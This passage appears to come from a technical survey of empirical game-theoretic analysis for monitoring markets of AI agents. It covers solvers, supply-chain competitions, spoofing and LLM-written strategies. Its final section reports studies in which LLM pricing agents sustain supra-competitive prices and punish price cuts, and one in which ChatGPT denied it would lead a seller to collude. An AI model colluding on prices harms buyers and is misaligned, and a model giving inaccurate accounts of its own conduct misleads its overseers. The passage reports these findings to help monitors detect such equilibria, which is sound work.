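Published studies often fall far short of such numbers. Tuyls and colleagues analysed three versions of the Go program AlphaGo from records of 63 to 133 games per pair. They could guarantee with only 78% confidence that every estimated win rate was within 15 percentage points of the true one, so the regret could be as high as 30 points. For a small poker game with three strategies per player, they had 100 samples per pair of strategies, but would have needed 886,000 to estimate the payoffs to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

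These guarantees hold for any distribution of payoffs within the range, so they are usually pessimistic. Bootstrapping gives a tighter estimate. The analyst draws new samples at random from the simulated payoffs, rebuilds the table from them, recalculates the regret of the proposed equilibrium, and repeats this many times. In a small auction that Wellman and colleagues simulated 20 times per combination, even a sharper formula that also uses the known variance of the payoffs allowed payoff errors of up to 5.6, and hence a regret of about 11. Bootstrapping put the regret below 0.72 with 95% confidence, and the true regret was 0.01. But Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, warn that bootstrapping can be too optimistic when payoffs are skewed or contain outliers. Rare but ruinous price wars in a market would produce such payoffs.

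They also proved that if every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, every true equilibrium appears in the estimated game as a state with regret of at most 2ε. This result matters more to a monitor because an analyst who lists all such states, and not only the exact equilibria, will not overlook a harmful equilibrium among the strategies in the table. Some states on the list will be false positives, but their true regret is at most 4ε. To save simulations, Areyan Viqueria and colleagues sample in rounds and stop sampling payoffs they have already estimated well enough. In their tests this often needed far less data than sampling all payoffs equally, although it can run out of budget before it reaches the desired accuracy.

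### Payoff errors and the threshold

An analyst can identify the equilibria correctly and still forecast the wrong outcome. Suppose an analyst estimates from simulation that c, what two undercutters earn when they meet, is 2, give or take 0.5. Matching spreads when the share of matchers is above c/(1 + c), which is 0.60 if c is 1.5 and 0.71 if c is 2.5. All-matchers and all-undercutters are equilibria in either case, but a market with 65% matchers moves towards high prices if c is 1.5 and towards low prices if c is 2.5.

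Errors in other payoffs can matter more. Against a matcher, an undercutter earns 3 and another matcher earns 4. If the estimate of 3 is off by up to 0.5 in either direction, the threshold can lie anywhere between 0.57 and 0.80, a range twice as wide. The range is wider because most meetings near the threshold are with matchers, so a seller's choice depends mainly on what it earns against them.

To learn the direction of drift, a monitor should therefore concentrate its simulations on the payoffs that most affect the threshold, which is a different allocation from the one an analyst looking for equilibria would use. It can also bootstrap the threshold and report a range. If the current share of matchers lies inside that range, there is not yet enough simulation data to tell which way the market is going.

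### Early buying in a supply-chain competition

The Trading Agent Competition provides an unusually good test of EGTA, because independent teams built the agents and the organisers' simulator was the market itself. In its supply-chain game, six agents each run a computer maker for 220 simulated days, buying components from eight suppliers, assembling PCs and competing for customers. In *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues describe the game's first year, when they entered their own agent, Deep Maize.

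Under the 2003 rules, components cost half their base price on the first day and were never cheaper afterward. Each agent therefore had good reason to order most of its supply for the year that day, before anyone knew how many PCs customers would want. If all the agents did this and demand was low, they had too many components and sold at a loss. The Deep Maize team saw this incentive and at first held back from large first-day orders to avoid encouraging the practice.

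The practice spread anyway. One agent, TacTex, ordered 8,000 of each component from each supplier in its first qualifying game. More teams followed during the first seeding round, and by the second most teams bought aggressively, including all nine whose agents placed above Deep Maize. Nobody mentioned the subject on the competition's message boards. Teams watched what worked for others, and within weeks this had shifted the mix of strategies towards a state that was bad for the agents' own principals.

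Deep Maize's designers responded with a blocking strategy. On the first day, their agent asked every supplier for 85,000 units of each component, or 170 days of output. Suppliers reserved the capacity and had little to offer agents that came later that day. Deep Maize then accepted only a small part of the order. In the second semifinal, agents averaged a profit of $7.0 million in the group where Deep Maize did this and a loss of $17.5 million in the other group. The two groups contained different agents, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own. Over all semifinal and final games, agents averaged a profit of $4.0 million with blocking and a loss of $4.0 million without it, a difference that was only marginally significant.

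To isolate the effect, Estelle and colleagues built an empirical game after the tournament with two versions of Deep Maize, one that bought aggressively on the first day and one that treated that day like any other. They ran at least 30 games for each combination, with and without an agent that blocked. Customer demand varied so much between games that it could hide a strategy's effect, so they estimated how profits depended on demand and adjusted for the differences. Wellman and colleagues describe a supply-chain study in which this kind of correction cut the number of simulations needed by up to half.

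Each additional aggressive agent reduced the group's total profit by $20.9 million. Even so, without blocking, agents bought aggressively 82% of the time in the equilibrium where they all choose the same odds, and lost $9.6 million each. With one agent blocking, there were two such equilibria. Agents bought aggressively 3% of the time in one and 99% in the other, and earned $5.9 million and $7.0 million each. Buying aggressively made little difference with blocking because early orders no longer got through.

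The 82% fits the field's rush into early buying, but it explained an outcome the researchers had already seen. The early warning in 2003 came from reading the rules and watching rivals' orders. The empirical game added evidence that the rush was an equilibrium, and so would not correct itself once teams noticed their losses.

The organisers tried to stop early buying in 2004 by changing how suppliers set prices, dividing the customer market into segments and charging for storage. Early buying stayed very high in the qualifying round, so they raised storage costs fivefold for the remaining rounds. Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman report in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition* that first-day orders in games without blocking were still 14% higher than in 2003.

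They then asked what storage cost would have worked. The simulated agents were again versions of Deep Maize, and each placed between 0 and 1.5 times its standard first-day order. For annual storage costs of 0%, 50%, 100%, 150% and 200% of a component's value, the analysts looked for combinations of multiples with low regret and added up the six agents' multiples in each. A total of 3.0 meant that on the first day the agents had claimed a third of the suppliers' capacity for the whole game.

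| | First-day orders, all six agents |
|---|---|
| Level the analysts treated as acceptable | below 2.0 |
| Predicted at the finals' storage cost | 3.0 to 4.5 |
| What entrants did | somewhat above 4.5 |
| Predicted at a storage cost of 320% | 2.7 to 3.3 |

The analysis correctly found that heavy early buying remained rational under the new rules, which was what mattered most to the organisers. It also found that higher storage costs reduce early buying, but not by enough. Its range for early buying was too low, perhaps because the entrants' agents differed from Deep Maize in ways that made early orders more attractive to them.

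The result for 320% also shows the risk of extrapolating from a regression. A straight line through the results up to 200% predicted that early orders would fall below 2.0 at a storage cost of 320%. When Kiekintveld and colleagues simulated that cost, orders barely fell any further and agents almost always lost money. *Empirical Mechanism Design* (Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2006) likewise concluded that no reasonable storage cost would have been likely to work. If the organisers had known this in advance, they could have changed the suppliers' pricing again instead.

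The organisers could hardly have found out in time, because they had to act between two rounds of one tournament. The study took 2,670 games over six months and covered about 10% of the possible combinations. Running more games in parallel would have helped. A monitor should probably build the simulator and the first payoff table before there is any sign of trouble, and then update them.

### Spoofing in simulated financial markets

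In the supply-chain game, a rule change failed because it barely changed agents' incentives. Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman used EGTA to study a case in which one dishonest participant changes everyone else's incentives. A stock exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Traders can use it to predict prices, since many offers to buy suggest that the price will rise. A spoofer exploits this by placing large orders that it does not want filled. For example, it can buy shares, post false buy orders to push up the price, sell the shares and cancel the false orders.

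The model has two main types of honest trader. Some ignore the order book, so spoofing cannot mislead them directly. Others use the book to estimate how likely an order at a given price is to be filled. Without a spoofer, this second strategy does well enough to survive in equilibrium, and the traders who use it make prices more accurate and raise the total gains from trade. But their reliance on the order book also makes spoofing profitable.

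Wang, Wellman and two co-authors published a fuller version in 2021. According to a summary by Wellman and colleagues, it covered 18 market settings that varied in the number of traders and in how random the market was. Each setting was solved once with a spoofer and once without, for 36 empirical games in all. Each setting must be solved again with the spoofer because a simulation that adds one but keeps the mix of honest traders fixed shows only the immediate damage. In reality, some of the traders who lose money will stop trusting the order book, which makes the market harder to manipulate but also means that those traders ignore useful information.

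Wang and Wellman found that spoofing usually lowered both the total gains from trade and the share of traders who learn from the order book. In most settings, however, some traders still learned from the order book in equilibrium because doing so was profitable despite the false orders. The market therefore stayed open to manipulation.

A falling share of order-book learners could therefore be a sign of spoofing, and a monitor might detect that decline with the methods of the previous section. It would be a weak sign by itself, because these traders may also leave when the order book becomes less informative for reasons other than manipulation. The predictions also haven't been checked against strategies chosen by independent teams, as was possible in the supply-chain competition.

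### Strategies and simulators that someone had to choose

The main objection to EGTA is that it covers only the strategies that analysts thought to include, and estimates their payoffs in a simulator that may not match the real setting. Sample-size guarantees do not help with either problem, because running more simulations only makes the payoff estimates more accurate for the simulated game.

The 2004 final shows how serious this can be. The winner, FreeAgent, bought processors on the first day like most of its rivals, but used its first-day requests for all other components to block those rivals. Some agents never recovered. Deep Maize lost an average of $5.1 million per game, and SouthamptonSCM lost $10.4 million. The storage-cost study varied only the size of first-day orders, so it could not have predicted this. The organisers had already changed the pricing rules to make Deep Maize's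 2003 version of blocking useless, but another team found a version that still worked.

Adding strategies one at a time does not guarantee steady progress either. Wellman and colleagues give an example of a game with four strategies, in which the analyst starts with one and adds the others in order. The equilibria of the four successive tables have regrets of 3, 4, 5 and 0, measured against all four strategies. An analyst who stopped after three strategies could not tell from the table that regret had risen with each addition.

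One reply is that only some of the results depend on the list of strategies being complete. Adding strategies can raise a state's regret but never lower it, because it gives agents more ways to gain by switching. So if the analysis finds a profitable switch, the state is not an equilibrium, whatever other strategies exist. A state with no such switch may still be unstable, because the list may omit a strategy that would be profitable. In the price-matching market, for example, a seller that offered secret discounts could take customers from matchers without triggering a response and earn nearly 8 instead of 4, so all-matchers would no longer be an equilibrium. A monitor should look hard for such strategies before announcing that high prices will last.

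An analyst can also build the list from agents that other people have made. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, analysed agents that teams had entered in the 2005 and 2006 competitions. An overseer of AI agents could likewise run the products that people use, with typical instructions, and add to the list any that fit no existing type. Algorithms can search for new strategies too, as the next section explains. Neither approach would have been certain to find FreeAgent's trick before its designers did, but both make the list depend less on one person's imagination.

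It is harder to show that the simulator is accurate. The supply-chain study had the real rules and server and a known distribution of demand, but its range was still too low. No one has an exact simulator of a real market, with its buyers, costs and entry of new firms. An overseer can reduce the risk of error by checking simulated payoffs against recorded ones for mixes that have occurred, and by varying uncertain assumptions, as the spoofing study did with its 18 settings. If all-matchers is stable under every plausible assumption about buyers, the warning deserves attention. If it is stable only when buyers never compare more than two sellers, the overseer should first find out how many they do compare.

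## What meta-game solvers return

A payoff table shows what each strategy earns against the others, but monitoring a population also requires knowing where the mix could settle. A *meta-game solver* is an algorithm that takes an empirical game and returns a distribution over strategy types or combinations of them. An output such as "two thirds matchers" is the solution to a mathematical problem, not a forecast, although it looks like a population state. Different solvers solve different problems, so from the same four payoffs in the price-matching market, standard solvers return matcher shares of 0%, 50%, 55%, 67% and 100%.

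### Nash equilibria and how to pick one

The most cautious approach is to use a solver that lists every Nash equilibrium. In the price-matching market, these are matcher shares of zero, two thirds and one. Analysts who want a single answer have to add a selection rule. For example, choosing the equilibrium with the highest total profit gives a matcher share of one.

Another common rule picks the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its weight. Entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the strategies, where p is each strategy's share. It is 0.64 for the equilibrium with two-thirds matchers and zero for the other two, so this rule returns the only unstable equilibrium of the three.

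The maximum-entropy rule makes more sense in the two-player zero-sum games it was meant for, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) introduced Nash averaging to rank agents in these games. The method scores each agent by its average payoff against the maximum-entropy equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, all three strategies score zero. If someone adds a second copy of rock, a plain average over the four entries ranks paper first because it beats both rocks. Nash averaging splits rock's one-third weight between the two copies, so every score stays at zero.

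In two-player zero-sum games, the maximum-entropy equilibrium is always unique. As *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains, any blend of two equilibrium strategies is itself an equilibrium strategy, so the equilibria form one connected set with a single most even point. The price-matching market is not zero-sum, because two sellers together earn 8, 3 or 4 depending on their strategies. A half-and-half blend of its two stable equilibria is not an equilibrium. The entropy rule picks the most mixed of the market's three separate equilibria, regardless of whether it is stable.

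A third rule, the *limiting logit equilibrium*, imagines agents that make fewer and fewer mistakes. In the price-matching market, a matcher earns 3x − 2 more than an undercutter when the share of matchers is x, and the rule solves

x = 1 / (1 + e^(−(3x − 2)/τ))

for smaller and smaller values of τ, the amount of noise in agents' choices. When τ is very large, agents choose at random and x is one half. At τ = 1 it is about 20%, and as τ approaches zero it falls to zero.

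Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) note in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that this kind of method tends to select risk-dominant equilibria, where departing alone brings a large loss. Undercutting is the risk-dominant equilibrium here, because a lone matcher among undercutters loses 2, while a lone undercutter among matchers loses only 1. This selection rule has also approximated how people play in experiments. But it describes agents that start out undecided, unlike sellers who already match prices.

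### Correlated equilibria

In a *correlated equilibrium*, a device draws a combination of strategies and sends each agent only its own part as an instruction. No agent can gain by deviating from its instruction after receiving it. A *coarse* correlated equilibrium has a weaker requirement, that no agent can gain by committing to a fixed strategy before it receives its instruction. Nash equilibria are the special case in which the agents' instructions are independent.

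These equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria, which can be intractable to find in large general games. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that they form a convex set, so any blend of two of them is another. Convexity also makes the answer less informative. In the price-matching market, suppose a public signal tells both sellers to match with probability q and both to undercut otherwise. Neither seller gains by disobeying, whatever q is, so every matcher share from 0% to 100% is consistent with a correlated equilibrium.

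In the maximum-entropy equilibrium, both sellers match 37% of the time, both undercut 26% of the time, and one does each the remaining 37%. On average, 55% of sellers match. Without a signal to coordinate them, a population with that share of matchers would drift to all undercutters. A monitor should therefore look for a plausible signal, such as a price feed that all the agents read, before relying on the 55% figure.

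### α-Rank

Replicator dynamics can also serve as a solver. The analyst picks a starting mix, usually equal shares, follows the equation and reports the mix it ends at. In the price-matching market, equal shares fall below the two-thirds threshold, so the population ends up all undercutters. With many strategies, however, the paths are hard to chart.

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) replaced these paths with a random walk between a limited number of states. Each player becomes a population of m agents. With m = 50, the price-matching market becomes two groups of 50 sellers, and each seller meets only sellers from the other group. In each state, everyone within a group uses the same strategy, so there are four states: both groups match, both undercut, only the first matches, or only the second matches.

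Occasionally one agent, a mutant, tries another strategy. Members of its group compare payoffs in random pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. If the mutant's strategy earns d more than the old one, an agent with the old strategy copies a mutant it meets with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αd)). The *selection intensity* α sets how much payoffs matter. At α = 0 the probability is 1/2 whatever the payoffs, and at high α agents almost always copy the better strategy.

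The number of mutants rises or falls by one at a time until it reaches zero or m. At each step a fall is e^(−αd) times as likely as a rise. Adding up the resulting series gives the *fixation probability*, the chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over the whole group:

ρ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αd) + e^(−2αd) + … + e^(−(m−1)αd)) = (1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd))

When d is zero, every agent's strategy has the same chance of taking over, so ρ is 1/m.

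Mutants are so rare in this model that each one takes over or dies out before the next appears. The walk therefore changes one group's strategy at a time. If each group k can choose among S_k strategies, the number of possible single changes from any state is the sum of (S_k − 1) over the groups. Each change is equally likely to be tried, with probability η equal to one over that number. The *transition matrix* C lists the probability of moving between each pair of states:

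- ηρ(d) if the states differ in one group's strategy;
- zero if they differ in more than one;
- whatever probability remains for staying put.

Any mutant has some chance of success, so the walk can reach every state from any other. It therefore has a unique *stationary distribution* π, the solution of πC = π, which gives the long-run fraction of time the walk spends in each state, regardless of where it started. α-Rank ranks the states by these fractions.

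### Why α-Rank can handle cycles

A single population of 50 is enough for rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a win pays 1, a loss pays −1, and α is 0.1. If everyone plays rock, a mutant that plays paper earns 2 more than its opponent and takes over with a probability of 18%. A mutant that plays scissors takes over only about once in 100,000 times. The walk goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and spends a third of its time on each.

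The Nash equilibrium also gives each strategy a third, but it describes three strategies coexisting in steady proportions. In α-Rank's model, the whole population uses one strategy at a time, and mutants keep displacing it with another. Omidshafiei and colleagues also test a biased version of the game, in which the Nash equilibrium becomes 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16. At high selection intensity, α-Rank still gives each strategy a third, because the bias does not change which strategy displaces which. Reading either result as a forecast of steady shares would miss this cycle, which appears in α-Rank's transition matrix.

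The theory behind this uses the game's *response graph*, which has a node for every combination of strategies and an arrow wherever one player can switch strategies without lowering their own payoff. A sink is a group of nodes with a path between any two of them and no arrows leading out. A *Markov-Conley chain* is a random walk within a sink. A sink with a single node is a Nash equilibrium in which no player mixes strategies, while rock-paper-scissors has one sink that contains the whole cycle. As α grows, moves to lower payoffs become vanishingly rare, and α-Rank's walk approaches a random walk along the arrows.

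Omidshafiei and colleagues proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains at least one sink. Some attractors contain more than one, so a monitor that counts sinks can overcount the places where a market could settle. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) showed this with examples that include a two-player game with two sinks but only one attractor, disproving an earlier conjecture that every attractor contains exactly one sink. The conjecture does hold in zero-sum games and in potential games, where a single quantity rises whenever any player makes a profitable switch. The price-matching market is a potential game, so its two sinks, all-matchers and all-undercutters, are its two attractors.

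### The solvers compared on the price-matching market

With two groups of 50 sellers and α = 0.1, a mutant's chances in the price-matching market are as follows:

| Change | Gain d | Chance that the mutant takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups match → one undercuts | −1 | 0.07% |
| One undercuts → both match | +1 | 9.6% |
| One undercuts → both undercut | +2 | 18% |
| Both undercut → one matches | −2 | 0.001% |

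In the long run the walk makes each change as often as its reverse. The time it spends in two neighbouring states therefore differs by a factor of ρ(d)/ρ(−d), which simplifies to e^((m−1)αd). Going from both matching to both undercutting takes a step with d = −1 and one with d = +2, so the ratio is

time with both undercutting / time with both matching = e^((m−1)α) = e^4.9 ≈ 134

Both groups undercut 99.3% of the time and both match 0.7% of the time. A higher α makes the result more lopsided still.

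| Solver | Result |
|---|---|
| All Nash equilibria | 0%, 67% or 100% matchers |
| Nash equilibrium with the highest total profit | 100% matchers |
| Maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium | 67% matchers |
| Maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium | 55% matchers |
| Limiting logit equilibrium | 0% matchers |
| Replicator dynamics from equal shares | 0% matchers |
| α-Rank, α = 0.1 | both groups undercut 99.3% of the time |
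| α-Rank, infinite α | both match half the time, both undercut half the time |

A monitor that ran only replicator dynamics from equal shares and α-Rank at a high but finite α would conclude that the market is heading for low prices. If 90% of sellers already match, that conclusion is wrong, because the market will move to all matchers and stay there, at the expense of buyers. The agreement between the two solvers provides little reassurance, because in this market both results depend on whether the threshold between the basins is above one half.

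α-Rank's figure of 99.3% is particularly easy to misread. It describes the very long run, in which the market has moved back and forth between the two states many times. The chance that a lone undercutter's strategy takes over a group of 50 matchers is about 1 in 1,400 at α = 0.1. At α = 1 it is about 1 in 3 × 10²¹. So the settings that make α-Rank most confident in undercutting are the same ones that make the high-price state last practically forever once the market is in it. α-Rank also has no state for a group with 70% matchers, so it cannot use the shares that a monitor has measured.

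The last row of the table relies on a small perturbation added to the walk. Without it, the walk could never leave a sink at infinite α, so the long-run result would depend on where the walk began. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) describes this usual remedy. If the perturbation makes all random jumps equally likely, the two sinks tie. The tie is the better answer for a monitor because it shows two places where the market can get stuck.

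The safest approach is to list all the equilibria or sinks, check whether each is stable, and then run the replicator dynamics from the measured shares instead of equal ones. Listing them all is feasible for a handful of strategy types but not for large games. Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020) object in *α^α-Rank* that α-Rank's matrix also grows exponentially with the number of players. Even with two strategies each, 25 players have about 33 million combinations. Their approximate version handled a game of that size without storing the full matrix. A market of interchangeable sellers needs only a few groups, so that growth matters most when many agents have distinct roles.

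The number of populations modeled can also change the result. The single-population version that Omidshafiei and colleagues use for rock-paper-scissors uses only what two strategies earn against each other. In the price-matching market, it therefore leaves out the 4 that matchers earn from one another, which keeps the price high. It counts only the 3 that an undercutter earns against a matcher and the 0 that the matcher earns, so undercutting appears to spread easily among matchers.

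### Duplicates and payoff errors

Some solvers give a different answer when the same strategy appears in the table more than once, which can happen if two companies sell the same pricing rule under different names. With three identical undercutters in the price-matching table, the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium changes from two thirds matchers to none, because spreading the weight over three copies raises the entropy of the all-undercutter equilibrium above that of the mixed one. Seven identical matchers and one undercutter would give all matchers instead.

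Starting from equal shares has the same weakness. If the table for the same market lists three matchers and one undercutter, equal shares mean 75% matchers, and the replicator dynamics now lead to all matchers. The limiting logit equilibrium switches too, since it starts from the same point.

Liu and colleagues propose *affinity entropy*, a measure that treats identical strategies as one, so the starting point in this example would remain at one half. Marris and colleagues avoid choosing an equilibrium. Their *deviation rating* is the payoff an agent would gain, or usually lose, by committing to a strategy in advance while the others follow a shared signal. The method uses the signal that makes the smallest of these losses as large as possible. In the price-matching market, that signal has both sellers match two thirds of the time and undercut the other third. A seller that commits to either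 strategy then loses two thirds on average, so both strategies have a rating of −2/3, however many copies the table contains. Like the tie in α-Rank, this equal rating fits a market with two stable outcomes but does not show which one is nearer.

Errors in the estimated payoffs can matter just as much. Suppose two undercutters earn c each when they meet, and α is 1. If c is 1.1, α-Rank has both groups undercutting 99.3% of the time. If c is 0.9, it has both groups matching 99.3% of the time. Yet both states are stable for both values of c, and the threshold only moves from 52% to 47%.

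At infinite α the result depends only on which of two payoffs is larger, so it takes less data to get right. If payoffs lie between −M and M, and the solver never has to compare two payoffs closer than Δ, Rowland and colleagues proved that

N > 8M² ln(2SK/δ) / Δ²

simulations of each combination are enough to get every comparison right with probability 1 − δ. Here S is the number of combinations and K the number of players. In the price-matching market S is 4, K is 2 and the closest payoffs differ by 1. If single profits lie between 0 and 4, subtracting 2 from all of them gives M = 2 without affecting the comparisons. About 185 simulated meetings per combination then give 95% confidence, compared with the 4,060 it took to estimate every payoff to within 0.1. The saving has a cost, because the comparisons identify the stable states but not the threshold between them.

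Analysts rarely know Δ in advance, so Rowland and colleagues also give a procedure that keeps sampling until the confidence intervals of the payoffs it compares no longer overlap. They also show how to convert the remaining uncertainty into a range for each state's share of π. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021) presents a method that samples the payoffs most likely to change the final ranking.

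### Searching for strategies that nobody uses yet

All these solvers take the list of strategies as given. The *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) method automates the EGTA loop, including the search for new strategies. In each round an *oracle*, usually a learning algorithm, searches for the strategy that earns the most against the solver's mix, and PSRO adds that strategy to the table. The search stops when the oracle finds nothing better or the budget runs out.

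A monitor can give the oracle the mix of strategies measured in the market, instead of the solver's mix, to see how much a newcomer could earn. In a market full of matchers, the oracle might find the seller who offers secret discounts, described in the previous section, which would suggest that high prices won't last. If the oracle finds nothing, that is weaker evidence that they will last, because a better oracle might have found a profitable strategy.

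PSRO can also miss equilibria. If matching and undercutting are the only options, a population of only matchers and a population of only undercutters are both equilibria, so PSRO stops immediately at whichever one it starts from and doesn't find the other. The monitor therefore needs to run it from several starting points.

Oracles have usually been neural networks, whose strategies are hard to interpret. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) instead had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write each new strategy as a commented program. The prompt contained the game's rules and either the current opponents' code or a description of it. After 20 rounds, they tested the resulting mixes in 1,000-throw matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs, most of which have patterns that a good player can exploit.

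| How the oracle produced strategies | Average net wins per match | Net loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, with revisions after testing | 160 | 38 |
| Language model, with evolutionary search | 51 | 25 |
| Language model, no information about opponents | 135 | 614 |
| Neural networks, reinforcement learning | −109 | 423 |

The third row shows how much the oracle's information about its opponents matters. Without it, the model wrote strategies that did well on average but lost very badly to at least one opponent. To find out how an entrant might exploit a market, a monitor should therefore give the oracle its best description of the strategies in use. In a repeated version of Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, the evolutionary variant scored 49 on average against three opponents, compared with 40 for a near-equilibrium strategy.

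Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind today's models, so current oracles can probably find better strategies. But its training data likely included advice on rock-paper-scissors, and a model may have less to draw on for an unfamiliar market. The readable code helps a monitor because it shows what to watch for. One of the best programs, for example, ran 32 predictors of the opponent's next move and gave most weight to those that had recently been right.

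The solver inside PSRO also affects which strategies the search finds, since each new strategy is a response to the mix the solver returns. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, compared ordinary Nash equilibria with a stricter kind, in which every agent must act sensibly given its beliefs at each decision point, even those that play never reaches. The stricter solver led to better empirical games when agents had complicated private information. In a market, it could rule out an equilibrium that depends on the threat of a price war no seller would start.

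Language models can now design the solvers too. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly, favouring the versions that score best. They ran each solver for 100 rounds of PSRO on four games and scored it by *exploitability*, the average amount a player could gain by switching to its best response. They then tested the best solver on 14 more games. Compared with solvers including Nash, α-Rank and a version of the replicator dynamics, it ranked in the top three on all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability on 12.

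Parts of the discovered solver were specific to the four training games, and its results on other games improved slightly when either of two more elaborate features was removed. The researchers wrote a simpler solver, PM-PSRO. It repeatedly subtracts the average payoff of all strategies in the table from each strategy's payoff, adds up the differences, and gives weight only to strategies with a positive total. Its exploitability on the test games was typically about 13% lower than the original's.

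These improvements matter most for finding an equilibrium quickly in games such as poker. Exploitability is zero at every Nash equilibrium, so zero exploitability in the price-matching market could mean all matchers, all undercutters or the unstable mix between them.

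## When choosing a pricing algorithm leads to collusion

Pricing algorithms are the best-studied case of a possible harmful equilibrium. The strategy that a firm chooses is now a whole algorithm, and the group at risk is buyers. The argument that a market can get stuck at high prices in this way has five premises:

1. Some pricing algorithms keep prices high when they meet one another.
2. Firms choose algorithms by the profit they bring.
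3. This choice has a collusive equilibrium, where no firm would earn more by switching algorithms alone.
4. Firms can reach that equilibrium in a realistic time.
5. It survives differences between firms, such as unequal costs.

If all five are true, prices can rise without any agreement between firms, and competition between algorithms will not bring them down again.

### The collusion index

Economists usually measure how far a market has gone towards monopoly by its profits:

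collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what firms earn in the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set all the prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated a market of four firms with a unit cost of 1. Each firm earns 0.08 a round at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05. An average profit of 0.14 is halfway between these, so the index is about 50%.

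The index can be misleading because it is based on profit. If all four firms charge 3.00, so many buyers leave the market that each firm earns only 0.03. The index is then about −40%, even though the remaining buyers pay far more than a monopolist would charge. A monitor should always look at prices as well.

### Algorithms that keep prices high together

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello let two Q-learning programs set prices against each other. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both returned to the high price.

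The punishment matters because prices can also be high without it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, which is sustained by rewards and punishments, from spurious collusion, in which the algorithms have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Spurious collusion is not an equilibrium, and it should end when a firm adopts a better algorithm.

Language models reach high prices without special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and was instructed to maximise long-run profit. One version of the instructions included a warning not to undermine profitability, and another included a statement that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above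 the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits.

The agents tended to respond to price cuts by cutting their own prices, and some of their written plans mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether these plans affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The researchers report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

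Other models behave quite differently. Lee gave all four firms in the market the same inexpensive model, ran each market 20 times for 200 rounds, and measured the last 50:

| Model used by all four firms | Average price | Collusion index | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
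| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |

The GPT agents were not competing. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level.

It is less clear that the Claude and Gemini markets are in equilibrium. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut them, Claude agents cut their own price in the next round only 18% of the time and Gemini agents 22%. If three rivals each respond independently with a probability of 20%, there is a 51% chance that none of them does. Lee calculates that a firm would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price from 2.05 to 1.50 if the others kept theirs unchanged. These agents may therefore be closer to sellers that always charge the high price than to matchers. A large cut might provoke a stronger response than the mostly spontaneous cuts in these runs did, which researchers could check by adding a test seller that makes one.

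Whether agents collude also depends on how the market is set up. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, found that GPT-5 nano mostly went straight to the competitive price. Their markets had two firms instead of four, and they told the agents the demand formula and offered only four prices, none above the monopoly level. Lee's agents never saw the formula and could charge anything up to 5. Some algorithms can clearly keep prices high together, but a test of one model in one market doesn't reliably predict how other models will behave or what will happen in other markets.

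### Whether firms choose algorithms by profit

Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, who found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This suggests that firms expect to profit from the technology. It does little to explain how a firm chooses between two algorithms, because the firm would need some idea of what each would earn.

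Merchants could try both versions of the GPT-4 instructions and keep the more profitable one without understanding why it did better. Even if they have never considered collusion, they may end up with the version that makes agents try to avoid price wars. Asking the model would not help, since ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller to collude.

In some markets, however, an online platform may choose the pricing algorithms instead of the firms. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* that platforms increasingly supply these algorithms to their sellers. A platform that gains from high prices has a reason to tune all of the algorithms together. Buyers would then pay more even if each seller could earn more with a different algorithm. A monitor should therefore also examine what the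 platform does.

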